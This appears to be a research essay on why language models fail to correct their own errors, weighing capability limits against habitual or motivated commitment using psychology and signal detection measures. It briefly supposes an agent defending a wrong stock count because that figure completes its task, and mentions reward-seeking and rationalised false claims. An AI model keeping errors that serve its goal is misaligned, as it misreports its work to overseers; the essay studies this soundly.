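# Motivated commitment or limited ability: how to tell why a language model fails to correct itself

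## Why a model may keep a wrong conclusion

Language models make mistakes on problems that take many steps, and they often fail at self-correction, which means finding and repairing an error in their own output without being told there is one. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because it tends to stay with a conclusion it has already reached. These two causes look much the same from the outside.

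Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has left after buying 5 boxes of 16 and selling 20. It writes that 5 × 16 = 96, subtracts 20 and answers 76, but the product is 80 and the correct answer is 60. The user writes, "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors." The model goes back over its steps, declares each one correct and repeats 76. The pencil problem is invented, but the error and the user's request come from research. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, use 5 × 16 = 96 as an example of the errors they insert into models' reasoning. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, sent models the same request about solutions they had got wrong. Research on such failures goes back at least to Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that a self-check sometimes made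 the answers worse.

One explanation is a capability limit: the model cannot identify or repair the error even when someone asks about it directly, under favourable conditions. This is implausible for a current model and 5 × 16, but much more plausible for other errors. If the model had read the 20 pencils as a delivery instead of a sale, it could well misread them the same way on a second look. Li conjectures that stronger models make fewer errors but "deeper" ones, in the logic or in the setup of the problem, and that these are harder to correct than arithmetic slips. The conjecture is based on error labels that the models themselves assigned, so it needs a human check before anyone relies on it.

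The alternative is commitment, a tendency to hold a conclusion more firmly than the evidence supports because the model has already reached it. Keeping an answer is often reasonable. The strongest of Li's three models, DeepSeek-Chat, solved 94% of the 500 problems, so replying "all correct" to every request for a check would have been right 94% of the time. A model that replies this way skips the check and misses the 6% of answers that are wrong, but that alone doesn't show that it favours its own answer over an equally well supported rival.

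A model's commitment to a wrong conclusion can be habitual or motivated. Habitual commitment comes from training patterns, message labels or the influence of earlier text, and it is equally strong whatever the conclusion is worth. The model may confirm 76 because its training texts contain many solutions followed by approval and few followed by a retraction, or because 76 is already in the conversation and agreement is the likelier continuation. Motivated commitment varies with how much the conclusion serves some goal the system pursues. The pencil example suggests no such goal. But suppose an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools over many steps, makes the same slip in a task that counts as finished once the stock exceeds 70. A stock of 76 would finish the task and a stock of 60 would not. If the agent defends 76 here, but would have dropped it had the threshold favoured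 the smaller number, its commitment is motivated.

A model may confirm 76 because its developer rewarded confident, consistent answers during training. The commitment is still habitual if the model would confirm 60, or any other figure already on the page, just as readily.

### "Could have" and "wanted to"

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes a model that lacks the knowledge to correct an error (knowledge deficiency) from one that has the knowledge but doesn't use it (activation failure). Its experiments aim to separate the two. Even if they succeed and show that a model could have caught its error, showing that the model wanted the conclusion would take further evidence.

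In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 answered that it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When asked separately, GPT-4 said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. It was therefore able to recognise its error, and it is hard to see what it stood to gain from claiming that 9677 has factors.

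Zhang and colleagues explain this without assuming that the model gains anything by keeping a wrong conclusion. On their test questions, GPT-4 began with Yes or No about 96% of the time, before giving any reasoning. A model of this type cannot test whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces one word, so it guesses. The guess stays in the conversation, and the model then writes an explanation that fits it, even if that requires a false multiplication.

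The separate question also made the task easier for GPT-4, because "Is 13 a factor of 9677?" points directly to the faulty claim, while a model rereading its own paragraph has to find that claim unaided. An isolated question like this one puts the same question or claim to the model in a new conversation that does not contain its earlier answer. A correct reply shows that the model can judge the claim, but not that it could have identified the claim as one to check.

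Researchers already use the phrase "motivated reasoning" rather loosely for language models. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of models that judge the work of other models, groups several findings under the heading of deference and motivated reasoning: sycophancy (favouring a position someone has stated over the truth), a growing tendency to seek reward during training, and reasoning that rationalises an answer already chosen. Reward-seeking involves a goal by definition, but a model can rationalise an answer without one, as GPT-4's factorisation suggests.

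### How a model writes, and what it sees when it rereads

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to course notes from Calvin University, a model generates tokens one at a time, from left to right, predicting each from everything before it. The model can contradict an earlier token but cannot remove it.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a small formal model of this, which it calls hypothesis lock-in. Given a question q, the language model first draws an initial hypothesis h₀ from P(h₀ | q). It then writes its reasoning R₁, R₂, … one token at a time, drawing each from P(Rₜ | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁). Finally, it gives an answer and a confidence based on the whole text. The reasoning follows the initial hypothesis because every step is conditioned on h₀, so tokens that agree with it get more probability and tokens that contradict it get little.

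This is the simplest account of habitual commitment, and it involves no goal. It is also an idealisation, because it assumes that a contradiction is unlikely. How unlikely must depend on training, since a system that has seen many texts with "wait, that is wrong" in the middle will write such words more readily. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model it covered recovered from some planted errors, so a model can sometimes break its commitment to an error.

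A conversation reaches the model as one sequence too. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, stresses that all models of this kind, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages together and gives each a role label, which marks the text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system. Hugging Face lists "user", "assistant" (the model's own messages) and "system" (directives on how the model should behave) as the common ones. The agents that Chen and colleagues study also have labels for private reasoning, tool results and stored memory. The model itself keeps no record between messages of what it wrote, so apart from the style of the text, only the label marks a sentence as the model's own.

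Experimenters can write a sentence themselves and label it as the model's. Tsui, for example, asks what 1 + 1 is, enters "The answer is 3" as the model's reply, and lets the model continue. This is called an injected error. A natural error is one the model made itself. Li collected natural errors by having each model solve the 500 problems and keeping the wrong solutions.

Natural and injected errors mislead in opposite directions. Natural errors are the ones this model is prone to make, so they over-represent errors it cannot detect, which is why Tsui prefers injection. An injected error may be one that the model would never have made. It can stand out from the surrounding text, which makes it easier to catch than the errors that cause trouble in use, and a model may treat it differently for reasons that have little to do with commitment to its own conclusions.

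Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they work towards a result and often go back over it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) define a reflection as the text between two successive candidate answers in such a trace. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer changes to the right one. More than 90% of the reflections they examined in eight reasoning models were confirmatory, though that figure includes reflections on answers that were right from the start.

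A reasoning trace can look as if the model is checking its answer when it isn't. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the model has determined its answer before the trace begins, and calls that answer pre-committed. The words "let me double-check this" in a trace are therefore weak evidence that the model checked anything.

Researchers can use a model's token probabilities to track when it settles on an answer. At any point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that after "The answer is" it gives 0.56 to 76 and 0.14 to 60. To compare just these two answers, we divide each probability by their sum, 0.70, which gives 0.8 for 76 and 0.2 for 60. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a study of models that reason about pictures, does a similar calculation over multiple-choice options before the reasoning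 and after each quarter of it. It counts a model as committed to a wrong final answer from the first of these five points at which that option takes the lead and keeps it, and calls the commitment premature if it happens by the midpoint. This happened in about a third of the wrong answers from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities after every reasoning step and often found that the model went from shifting guesses to a stable answer within a single step.

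In these two studies, "commitment" means only that the model's answer has stopped changing. This is a weaker sense than the one used above, since an option may lead early because the evidence the model can extract favours it. Confidence measured from token probabilities is also different from stated confidence. When Li asks a model to rate its confidence in a verdict as high, medium or low, the rating is itself generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

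Checking one's work involves detection, localisation and repair, and a model can fail at any of them. Li treats a solution as a series of steps ending in an answer. Detection means judging, from the problem and the solution, whether the solution is correct. Localisation means identifying the step where the first error occurs. Repair, which Li calls correction, means producing a new solution with the right answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) divides the task similarly. In the pencil example, detection is suspecting that 76 is wrong, localisation is tracing the error to 5 × 16, and repair is getting 80 and then 60.

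A model can complete some of these parts without the others. It may solve the problem afresh and arrive at 60 without ever noticing that 76 was wrong, and Chen and colleagues describe models that silently work out the right answer while leaving the faulty step unmentioned. Such a model counts as having corrected itself if the experimenter scores final answers, but not if the experimenter scores explicit objections. A model may also fail to fix an error after the faulty step has been located. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), prompts to recompute a step that an error detector had flagged corrected at most 11.8% of the model's errors. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows that some apparent self-corrections only repair the format of an answer, which lets the scoring software read it.

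### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of the difference between failing to see something and preferring not to see it. Her review of experiments on people, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), separates reasoning with an accuracy goal, where the aim is to reach the right conclusion whatever it is, from reasoning with a directional goal, where the aim is to reach one particular conclusion. She defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task" and leaves open how the mind represents it. This makes the definition easier to apply to machines, since it requires a preference about outcomes and makes no claim about feeling.

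Experimenters induce accuracy goals by making a wrong judgement matter more without making any one conclusion more attractive. For instance, they warn people that they will have to justify their verdict to others. People then rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. But in Philip Tetlock's experiments, the warning had no effect if it came after people had seen the evidence.

Accuracy goals help only if people have a better way of reasoning, recognise it as better and can use it when needed. If they lack one, trying harder doesn't help and sometimes makes matters worse, because they apply a faulty method more carefully. This limit is directly relevant to the pencil case.

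Kunda argues that people with directional goals, who prefer a particular conclusion, instead try to build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that the search is biased, and draw the conclusion only if the justification holds up. In one example, from her work with Rasyid Sanitioso, the experimenters led students to believe that either extraversion or introversion helps people succeed academically. Most of the students were extraverts. Those who heard that introversion helps came to see themselves as less extraverted than those who heard that extraversion helps, but still as extraverts. Their preference changed how they saw themselves, but what they already knew about themselves limited the change.

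If models resemble people in this, motivated commitment should be stronger the more room a question leaves for argument. Nobody can build a respectable case for 5 × 16 = 96, so on Kunda's account the pencil error is unlikely to be motivated. The resemblance is an assumption, however. GPT-4 wrote 13 × 745 = 9677, and a system that produces false premises that freely may not need a good justification the way Kunda's subjects did.

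Psychologists faced the same difficulty that GPT-4's factorisation presents. In the 1970s critics objected that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained in purely cognitive terms, because people's prior beliefs made flattering conclusions seem more plausible to them. Kunda accepts that this could explain many of the individual studies. She replies partly with studies of bodily arousal, in which people who had argued against their own views shifted their attitudes to match what they had argued, unless a tranquilliser had suppressed the arousal. Language models have no bodily arousal to suppress, so this test can't be used on them. Her evidence also includes studies that changed what people had reason to want, kept the evidence the same, and checked whether their conclusions changed. That method can be used on language models.

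### What each explanation predicts

The right remedy depends on why the model keeps the wrong conclusion. A capability limit calls for a stronger model or an outside check such as a calculator. A habit calls for different training examples or a different arrangement of the conversation. A motivated commitment calls for a change in what the system is pursuing, since it could use extra ability to produce better excuses. Of the three explanations, only motivated commitment implies that a goal is leading the model to keep its conclusion.

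The predictions depend on two kinds of stakes. Accuracy stakes are what is lost if the final answer is wrong, so they are higher when the number is a drug dose than when it is a count of pencils. Conclusion stakes are what the system gains if a particular conclusion stands, whether or not it is true. The stock threshold of 70 creates stakes of this kind, which can be reversed by making the smaller number finish the task. The table gives predictions for each explanation acting alone, but in a real model several may act together.

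| Test | Capability limit | Habitual commitment | Motivated commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the claim in isolation | The model still misses the error | The model catches the error | The model catches the error if the new conversation gives it no stake in the claim; otherwise it may go on defending it |
| Attribute the error to someone else | The model still misses the error | The model catches it more often if the habit hangs on the role label; no change if any earlier text has the same pull | No change if the conclusion is worth the same whoever states it; the model catches it more often if the goal is to protect its own record |
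| Raise accuracy stakes | Perhaps a longer check, with the same result | Little change, unless the new wording happens to set off a fresh solution | The model gives up the conclusion once an error costs more than the conclusion is worth |
| Reverse conclusion stakes | No change | No change | The model drops the old conclusion and starts to keep errors that favour the new one |

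## Testing whether the model can detect the error

A model's failure to correct a wrong conclusion is evidence of commitment only if the model could have detected the error. Researchers test this by asking the model about the error in isolation. If it still misses the error, limited ability is the simplest explanation, and there is little point in varying the stakes or who the error is attributed to.

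### How to ask

In the pencil example, the new conversation could contain the original problem, the model's complete solution with the question "Is this solution correct?", or just the claim that 5 × 16 = 96. The complete solution should be the main test because only it repeats the task the model failed, finding an error in a finished solution. With the problem alone, the model never sees the faulty step, and the single claim shows the model where the error is. These two versions help to explain a failure on the main test. A model that approves the complete solution but rejects 5 × 16 = 96 can do the arithmetic but overlooked the step.

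The question should leave open whether the solution is correct. "What mistake is there in this solution?" implies that there is one. The question also shouldn't mention who wrote the solution, because attribution alone can change the verdict and needs a separate test.

One reply isn't enough, because models choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, so repeating a question produces much the same reply each time. The experimenter therefore raises the temperature or varies the wording, asks perhaps ten times per solution, and records how often the model objects. To measure localisation and repair separately from detection, the experimenter also notes for each reply whether the model named the first faulty step and whether it reached 60.

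### Why correct solutions belong in the test

If the test includes only wrong solutions, a model that objects to everything scores 100%, so the experimenter can't distinguish it from one that can detect errors. The test therefore also needs correct solutions, written by the same model for problems of similar difficulty. An objection to a wrong solution is a hit, and an objection to a correct one is a false alarm.

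More thorough checking can increase false alarms as well as detections of real errors. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked models to find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions. The models gave one verdict on the whole solution, a verdict on each step, or a written check of each step. The more thorough the method, the less often they approved a solution with no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra verdict gives the model another chance to object. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will reject at least one step in about 40% of sound ten-step solutions (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

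Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to object. It assumes that each solution gives the model some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the model objects when this evidence exceeds a threshold. Wrong solutions give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act and when they hold back, uses the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

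d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average evidence from wrong solutions and the average from right ones, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model objects to wrong and right solutions equally often. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the model is biased against objecting, and a negative c means it is biased towards objecting.

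Suppose a model judges 100 of its wrong solutions and 100 of its right ones, first in isolation and then in the original conversations.

| | Objects to wrong solutions | Objects to right solutions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In isolation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| In the original conversation | 30% | 8% | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In isolation, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.40) = −0.253, so d′ = 0.524 + 0.253 ≈ 0.78 and c = −(0.524 − 0.253)/2 ≈ −0.14. In the conversation, z(0.30) = −0.524 and z(0.08) = −1.405, so d′ = −0.524 + 1.405 ≈ 0.88 and c = (0.524 + 1.405)/2 ≈ 0.96.

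Detection of the wrong solutions fell from 70% to 30%, but false alarms fell as well, and d′ barely moved. The model distinguishes right from wrong solutions about as well as before but needs more evidence before it objects. Someone who looked only at the wrong solutions might instead conclude that the model can no longer detect its errors. If it had objected to 30% of the wrong solutions and 25% of the right ones, d′ would have dropped to 0.15, which would mean that something about the original conversation, perhaps its length, makes the error harder to detect.

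The strength of the evidence that d′ "barely moved" depends on the number of solutions. With 100 of each kind, and assuming the samples are independent, the difference of 0.10 between the two d′ values has a standard error of about 0.29, so a real loss of several tenths could go unnoticed. With 1,000 of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.09.

### What a higher criterion can mean

A model may have good reason to object less often in the original conversation. Suppose it solves 94% of 500 problems, like the strongest model in Li's study, so that 30 solutions are wrong and 470 are right. At the isolated rates of 70% and 40%, it would raise 21 justified objections and 188 false ones. At the conversation's rates, it would raise 9 justified objections and about 38 false ones. A judge with a d′ of 0.88 who maximized correct verdicts would set c at about 3.1 and object to fewer than one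 wrong solution in a hundred. The model's c in the conversation is 0.96, so it objects more readily than that judge would. If the isolated test contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and the model can tell, part of the difference in c may be unrelated to who reached the conclusion.

Language models shift their criterion when told how common a category is. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts came from an AI, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it did not change, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. The average shift across all 72 was 1.19. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16.

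The invented model's criterion moved by 1.10 between the two settings, but the prompt alone could cause a shift that large. The experimenter should therefore use the same question, answer options and proportion of wrong solutions in both settings. Even then, a higher criterion could reflect habitual commitment, motivated commitment or ordinary caution.

The formulas for d′ and c also assume that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong solutions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative measure for cases where it doesn't:

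dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (s·z(H) − z(F))

Here s is the spread for right solutions divided by the spread for wrong ones. If s is 0.8 in the invented example, sensitivity rises from 0.74 in isolation to 1.09 in the conversation. If s is 1.25, it falls from 0.80 to 0.66. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate per setting aren't enough to tell which value of s is correct.

Asking the model for a graded verdict, for example from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong", helps because each grade can serve as a threshold with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a curve. The area under it requires no assumption about spreads and is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a more suspicious grade than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half.

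### Finding errors and fixing them

Much of the early disappointment with self-correction came from models judging correct answers to be wrong. Huang and colleagues had models answer grade-school math word problems, review their answers and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it switched, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

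Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tasks, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never reviewed a correct answer. This was the same mistake as testing detection only on wrong solutions. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models 3,270 yes/no questions and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Llama-3.1-8B overturned 58.8% of its correct answers and GPT-4o 11.3%. Changing a yes/no answer either corrects an error or introduces one, so the paper's accuracy figures also imply that Llama-3.1-8B changed about 67% of its wrong answers and GPT-4o about 29%. If a change of answer counts as an objection, Llama-3.1-8B has a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of −0.3, and GPT-4o has a d′ of about 0.7 and a c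 of 0.9. Llama-3.1-8B therefore corrected a far larger share of its errors, but it also overturned most of its correct answers, and GPT-4o was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this research up to May 2024 and found no major study that showed successful self-correction in general tasks with feedback from the prompted model alone. Some positive results relied on answer keys, and many others came from weak first prompts, which left easy improvements for the review to make. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model had to write text that included a list of required words. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8 without review, and adding the review lowered that to 75.1.

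Kamoi and colleagues conclude that feedback is the bottleneck, since models refine their answers well when the feedback is reliable. They recommend measuring error detection directly instead of inferring it from the final score. They also identify tasks where self-correction works, such as naming politicians born in New York, because the answer splits into separate names and checking one name is easier than producing the whole list. In an interview for *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM, Kamoi added that the reported successes often had an obvious answer, which made errors easy to spot.

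Tyen and colleagues tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. They marked the first mistake in each, if any, mostly with human annotators, who agreed almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in 52.87% of cases. To test repair, they had PaLM 2 replace the marked step with a different one and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the step was chosen at random.

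These gains show that knowing the location helps, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with it. The procedure never told PaLM 2 that it had made a mistake. It removed the faulty step and made the model write another, so the result is closer to a successful second attempt than to repair in the sense of section one's pencil example. Newer models would surely find more of these mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023, but skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes models that score highly on final answers but still struggle to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when they can see the correct solution.

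Li applied a similar division to 346 natural errors from three models. In the table, a hint is the model's own guess at the faulty step.

| Model | Errors | Called its solution wrong | Corrected it when asked to verify | Corrected it with a hint | Corrected it within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
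| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku called only 15 of its wrong solutions wrong but corrected 43, so it must have corrected at least 28 that it had approved when asked for a verdict. It probably did this by solving the problems again, though the prompts also differed in that the request for a verdict referred to "this solution" and the request for a correction to "your previous solution".

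Li concludes that detection varies eightfold between models, but tested only wrong solutions and didn't measure how often the models reject right ones. If, hypothetically, GPT-3.5 also rejected 75% of its right solutions and Claude 3 Haiku only 1%, their d′ would be about 0.2 and 1.05, and their ranking would reverse. Li also concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat went from 5 corrections to 8 out of 30, though that change is too small to mean much. These results don't contradict those of Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location of the error, because a wrong hint can mislead a model that would have done better without one.

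Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied a task with many acceptable answers. Eight models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. Three of the eight (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also judged the questions. When a question failed, the model that had written it reflected on the failure and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. A plain instruction to replace the failed questions did about as well as two of the three forms of written reflection, so much of the gain may come from having another attempt. Any test of repair should include a plain retry for comparison.

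In 85.4% of the failed second attempts, the model broke the same kind of rule as before. Chance alone would produce a rate of 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. The excess of about 11 points could come from commitment to the mistake or from a stable weakness in the model. The judges had already pointed out each failure, so the experiment mostly tests whether the model can repair an error rather than detect one.

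One model, o4-mini, reproduced a well-known riddle from the test while claiming in its reasoning that the riddle wasn't part of it. After failing, it justified the same choice again. Weatherhead and colleagues say that models can list the original test questions when asked. Asking for the list checks the models' knowledge separately from the task, but they don't report how often the models answered correctly, so missing knowledge may explain some of the repeated failures.

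### Facts the model knows and facts it doesn't

Zhang and colleagues did report such a rate in the study with the false factorisation of 9677. They wrote 500 questions on each of three topics: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. When a model answered wrongly, they extracted the false claim it had given in support of its answer, such as an incorrect factor or a nonexistent flight, and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%.

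All the claims in the test were false, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate, and a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. GPT-4 probably didn't have a general tendency to answer No, since its mistakes on the senator and flight questions were Yes answers. Still, a matching set of true claims would have shown how much of the 87% reflected its ability to tell true claims from false ones.

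Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, turned this design into an intervention and got nearly the opposite result. They put 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, to three models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B (which writes a reasoning trace first) and the much smaller ALLaM-2-7B. Most of the questions concern facts that rarely occur in training data. Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it. Sadi and colleagues dropped 17 in which the model hedged or refused, leaving 111.

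One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp, and the correct answer is Ichisuke Fujioka. GPT-OSS-120B named another engineer, then gave his employer and the city where he demonstrated the lamp. Sadi and colleagues cut the answer off at the wrong name, inserted Fujioka, and let the model continue. In a second version they inserted "Shoichi Tanaka", a plausible name that is also wrong. They also asked each question again in a new conversation and instructed the model to give the correct answer in one clear sentence. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, checked the claims that followed the first wrong fact.

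Inserting the true fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of wrong claims per answer from 1.70 to 0.75. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so the models didn't avoid errors by writing less.

Replacing the early mistake with another wrong fact helped about as much as correcting it, so the improvement after correction is weak evidence that the model was committed to the mistake. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both versions, 54.6% had no later error after the true fact and 60.8% had none after the false one, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). The models answered 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked them in isolation, and ALLaM-2-7B gave both correct answers.

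Sadi and colleagues attribute an error to commitment only if the true fact removes every later error and the model also answers correctly in isolation. One error in 111 met both conditions.

Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement and can't separate them. Any replacement might interrupt the elaboration that the original name supported, or some of the later claims might be independent inventions that appear less often after a new beginning. The selection of answers points towards the second explanation. They picked the 111 answers because these contained a wrong fact with further claims built on it, so almost all of them already had later errors. A fresh continuation would probably contain fewer, whatever name it began with.

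The two studies disagree mainly because they used different questions. Zhang and colleagues chose questions whose false answers would come with easily checked claims. GPT-4 needed no rare knowledge to recognise most of its false claims. It can test whether 13 divides 9677, and the flight list is in the question. Sadi and colleagues used long-tail questions, which they acknowledge are the least favourable setting for finding commitment. A model that has never learned who developed the arc lamp can't correct the name, however little it is committed to its answer. Under the rule Sadi and colleagues used, the share of errors due to commitment can't exceed the share of questions the model answers correctly in isolation, which was 2 in 111.

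The isolated questions also differed, since Zhang and colleagues asked about a specific claim and Sadi and colleagues repeated the original question. Repeating the question may underestimate a model's ability to detect its error, because a model that can't name Fujioka might still doubt the engineer it named. If GPT-4 were asked again whether 9677 is prime and told to answer in one sentence, it would probably guess No again, and the rule would then attribute the error to missing knowledge. A model's internal activations may also contain signs of an error that neither kind of question reveals.

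The experimenter can avoid much of this by sorting the errors before the main comparison. One batch of isolated runs, with correct solutions mixed in, shows which errors the model catches almost always, sometimes or almost never. The rates for the analysis should come from a second batch, because some errors end up in the "almost always" group by luck. Reusing the first batch would overstate how often the model catches these errors in isolation and so exaggerate any drop in the original conversation.

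Sadi and colleagues propose a follow-up restricted to questions that each model answers correctly in isolation, but models rarely make errors on such questions. Their first pool of questions, which they wrote themselves, produced at most one usable error, so they switched to SimpleQA. Experimenters usually have to plant errors to get many that a capable model can detect.

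## Presenting the same error as the model's own and as someone else's

Once a model has shown that it can detect an error in isolation, the experimenter can present the same text once as the model's own message and once as the user's. In the pencil example, this text is the solution that ends in 76. If the model corrects the user's 76 but leaves its own, it is able to make the correction, and something about the attribution stops it.

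### People who reject their own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) ran a version of this test on people in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 people in the United States five logic puzzles and asked them to justify their answers. The participants then saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. On one puzzle, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and argument as the other person's, and the reminder showed an answer the participant had not chosen.

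When the experimenters explained the swap afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed it. The main analysis covers 108 people who hadn't, of whom 60 (56%) rejected their own argument. They rejected 42 of the 64 arguments for wrong answers (66%) but only 18 of the 44 for right answers (41%), which gives a d′ of about 0.6, so they were somewhat able to tell the two apart. In a second experiment, people saw the puzzles once before writing their arguments, and 58% of those who missed the swap rejected their own.

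However, the swap changed two things at once. Participants believed that the argument came from someone else and that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues think people check an argument more thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion, so the disagreement may matter more than the authorship. The analysis also leaves out many of the better reasoners, because people who had solved the puzzle noticed the swap more often than people who hadn't (64% against 41%).

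People also favour their own claims when there are no arguments to judge. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked people to estimate life expectancy in several countries. They then presented an arbitrary figure as the participant's own earlier estimate and the participant's real estimate as another person's. In all four experiments, participants who missed the swap favoured the figure they believed was their own.

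A motive could explain this. People like to think well of themselves, so they may overrate their own judgement. But Trouche and colleagues point to earlier research in which people still favoured their own estimates after the researchers had allowed for overrating. They suggest that people have evolved to be cautious about anything others tell them, because other people's interests rarely match their own. On that account, people favour their own estimate by default, regardless of how good it is.

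### Measuring the blind spot

Tsui ran the test on 14 open-weight language models that answer without a reasoning trace. In one version, the error appears in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the same words appear in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply. A model counts as correcting an error if it then reaches the right final answer.

The blind spot compares the two correction rates:

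Blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error attributed to the model) / P(correct | error attributed to the user)

Tsui sets the blind spot to 0 if the model never corrects the user's errors. Suppose a model corrects 30% of the errors in its own text and 80% of the same errors in the user's. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625. If the 30% are all among the 80%, then for every 80 errors the model corrects in the user's text, it leaves 50 uncorrected in its own. A negative value means that the model corrects its own errors more often than the user's.

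The errors come from three datasets. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger, each with a wrong answer. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school word problems, each with a solution in which GPT-4.1 planted one error. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with solutions containing errors that a language model made, though usually not the model under test. The table gives the average share of errors that the 14 models corrected.

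| Dataset | User's errors | Own errors | Own errors followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averages 64.5% across models and datasets, but individual models vary widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own text, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Two closed models that allow this kind of insertion, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Four of the open models also averaged a blind spot of 62.8% on two tasks outside mathematics, ordering objects by logical clues and tracking shuffled objects.

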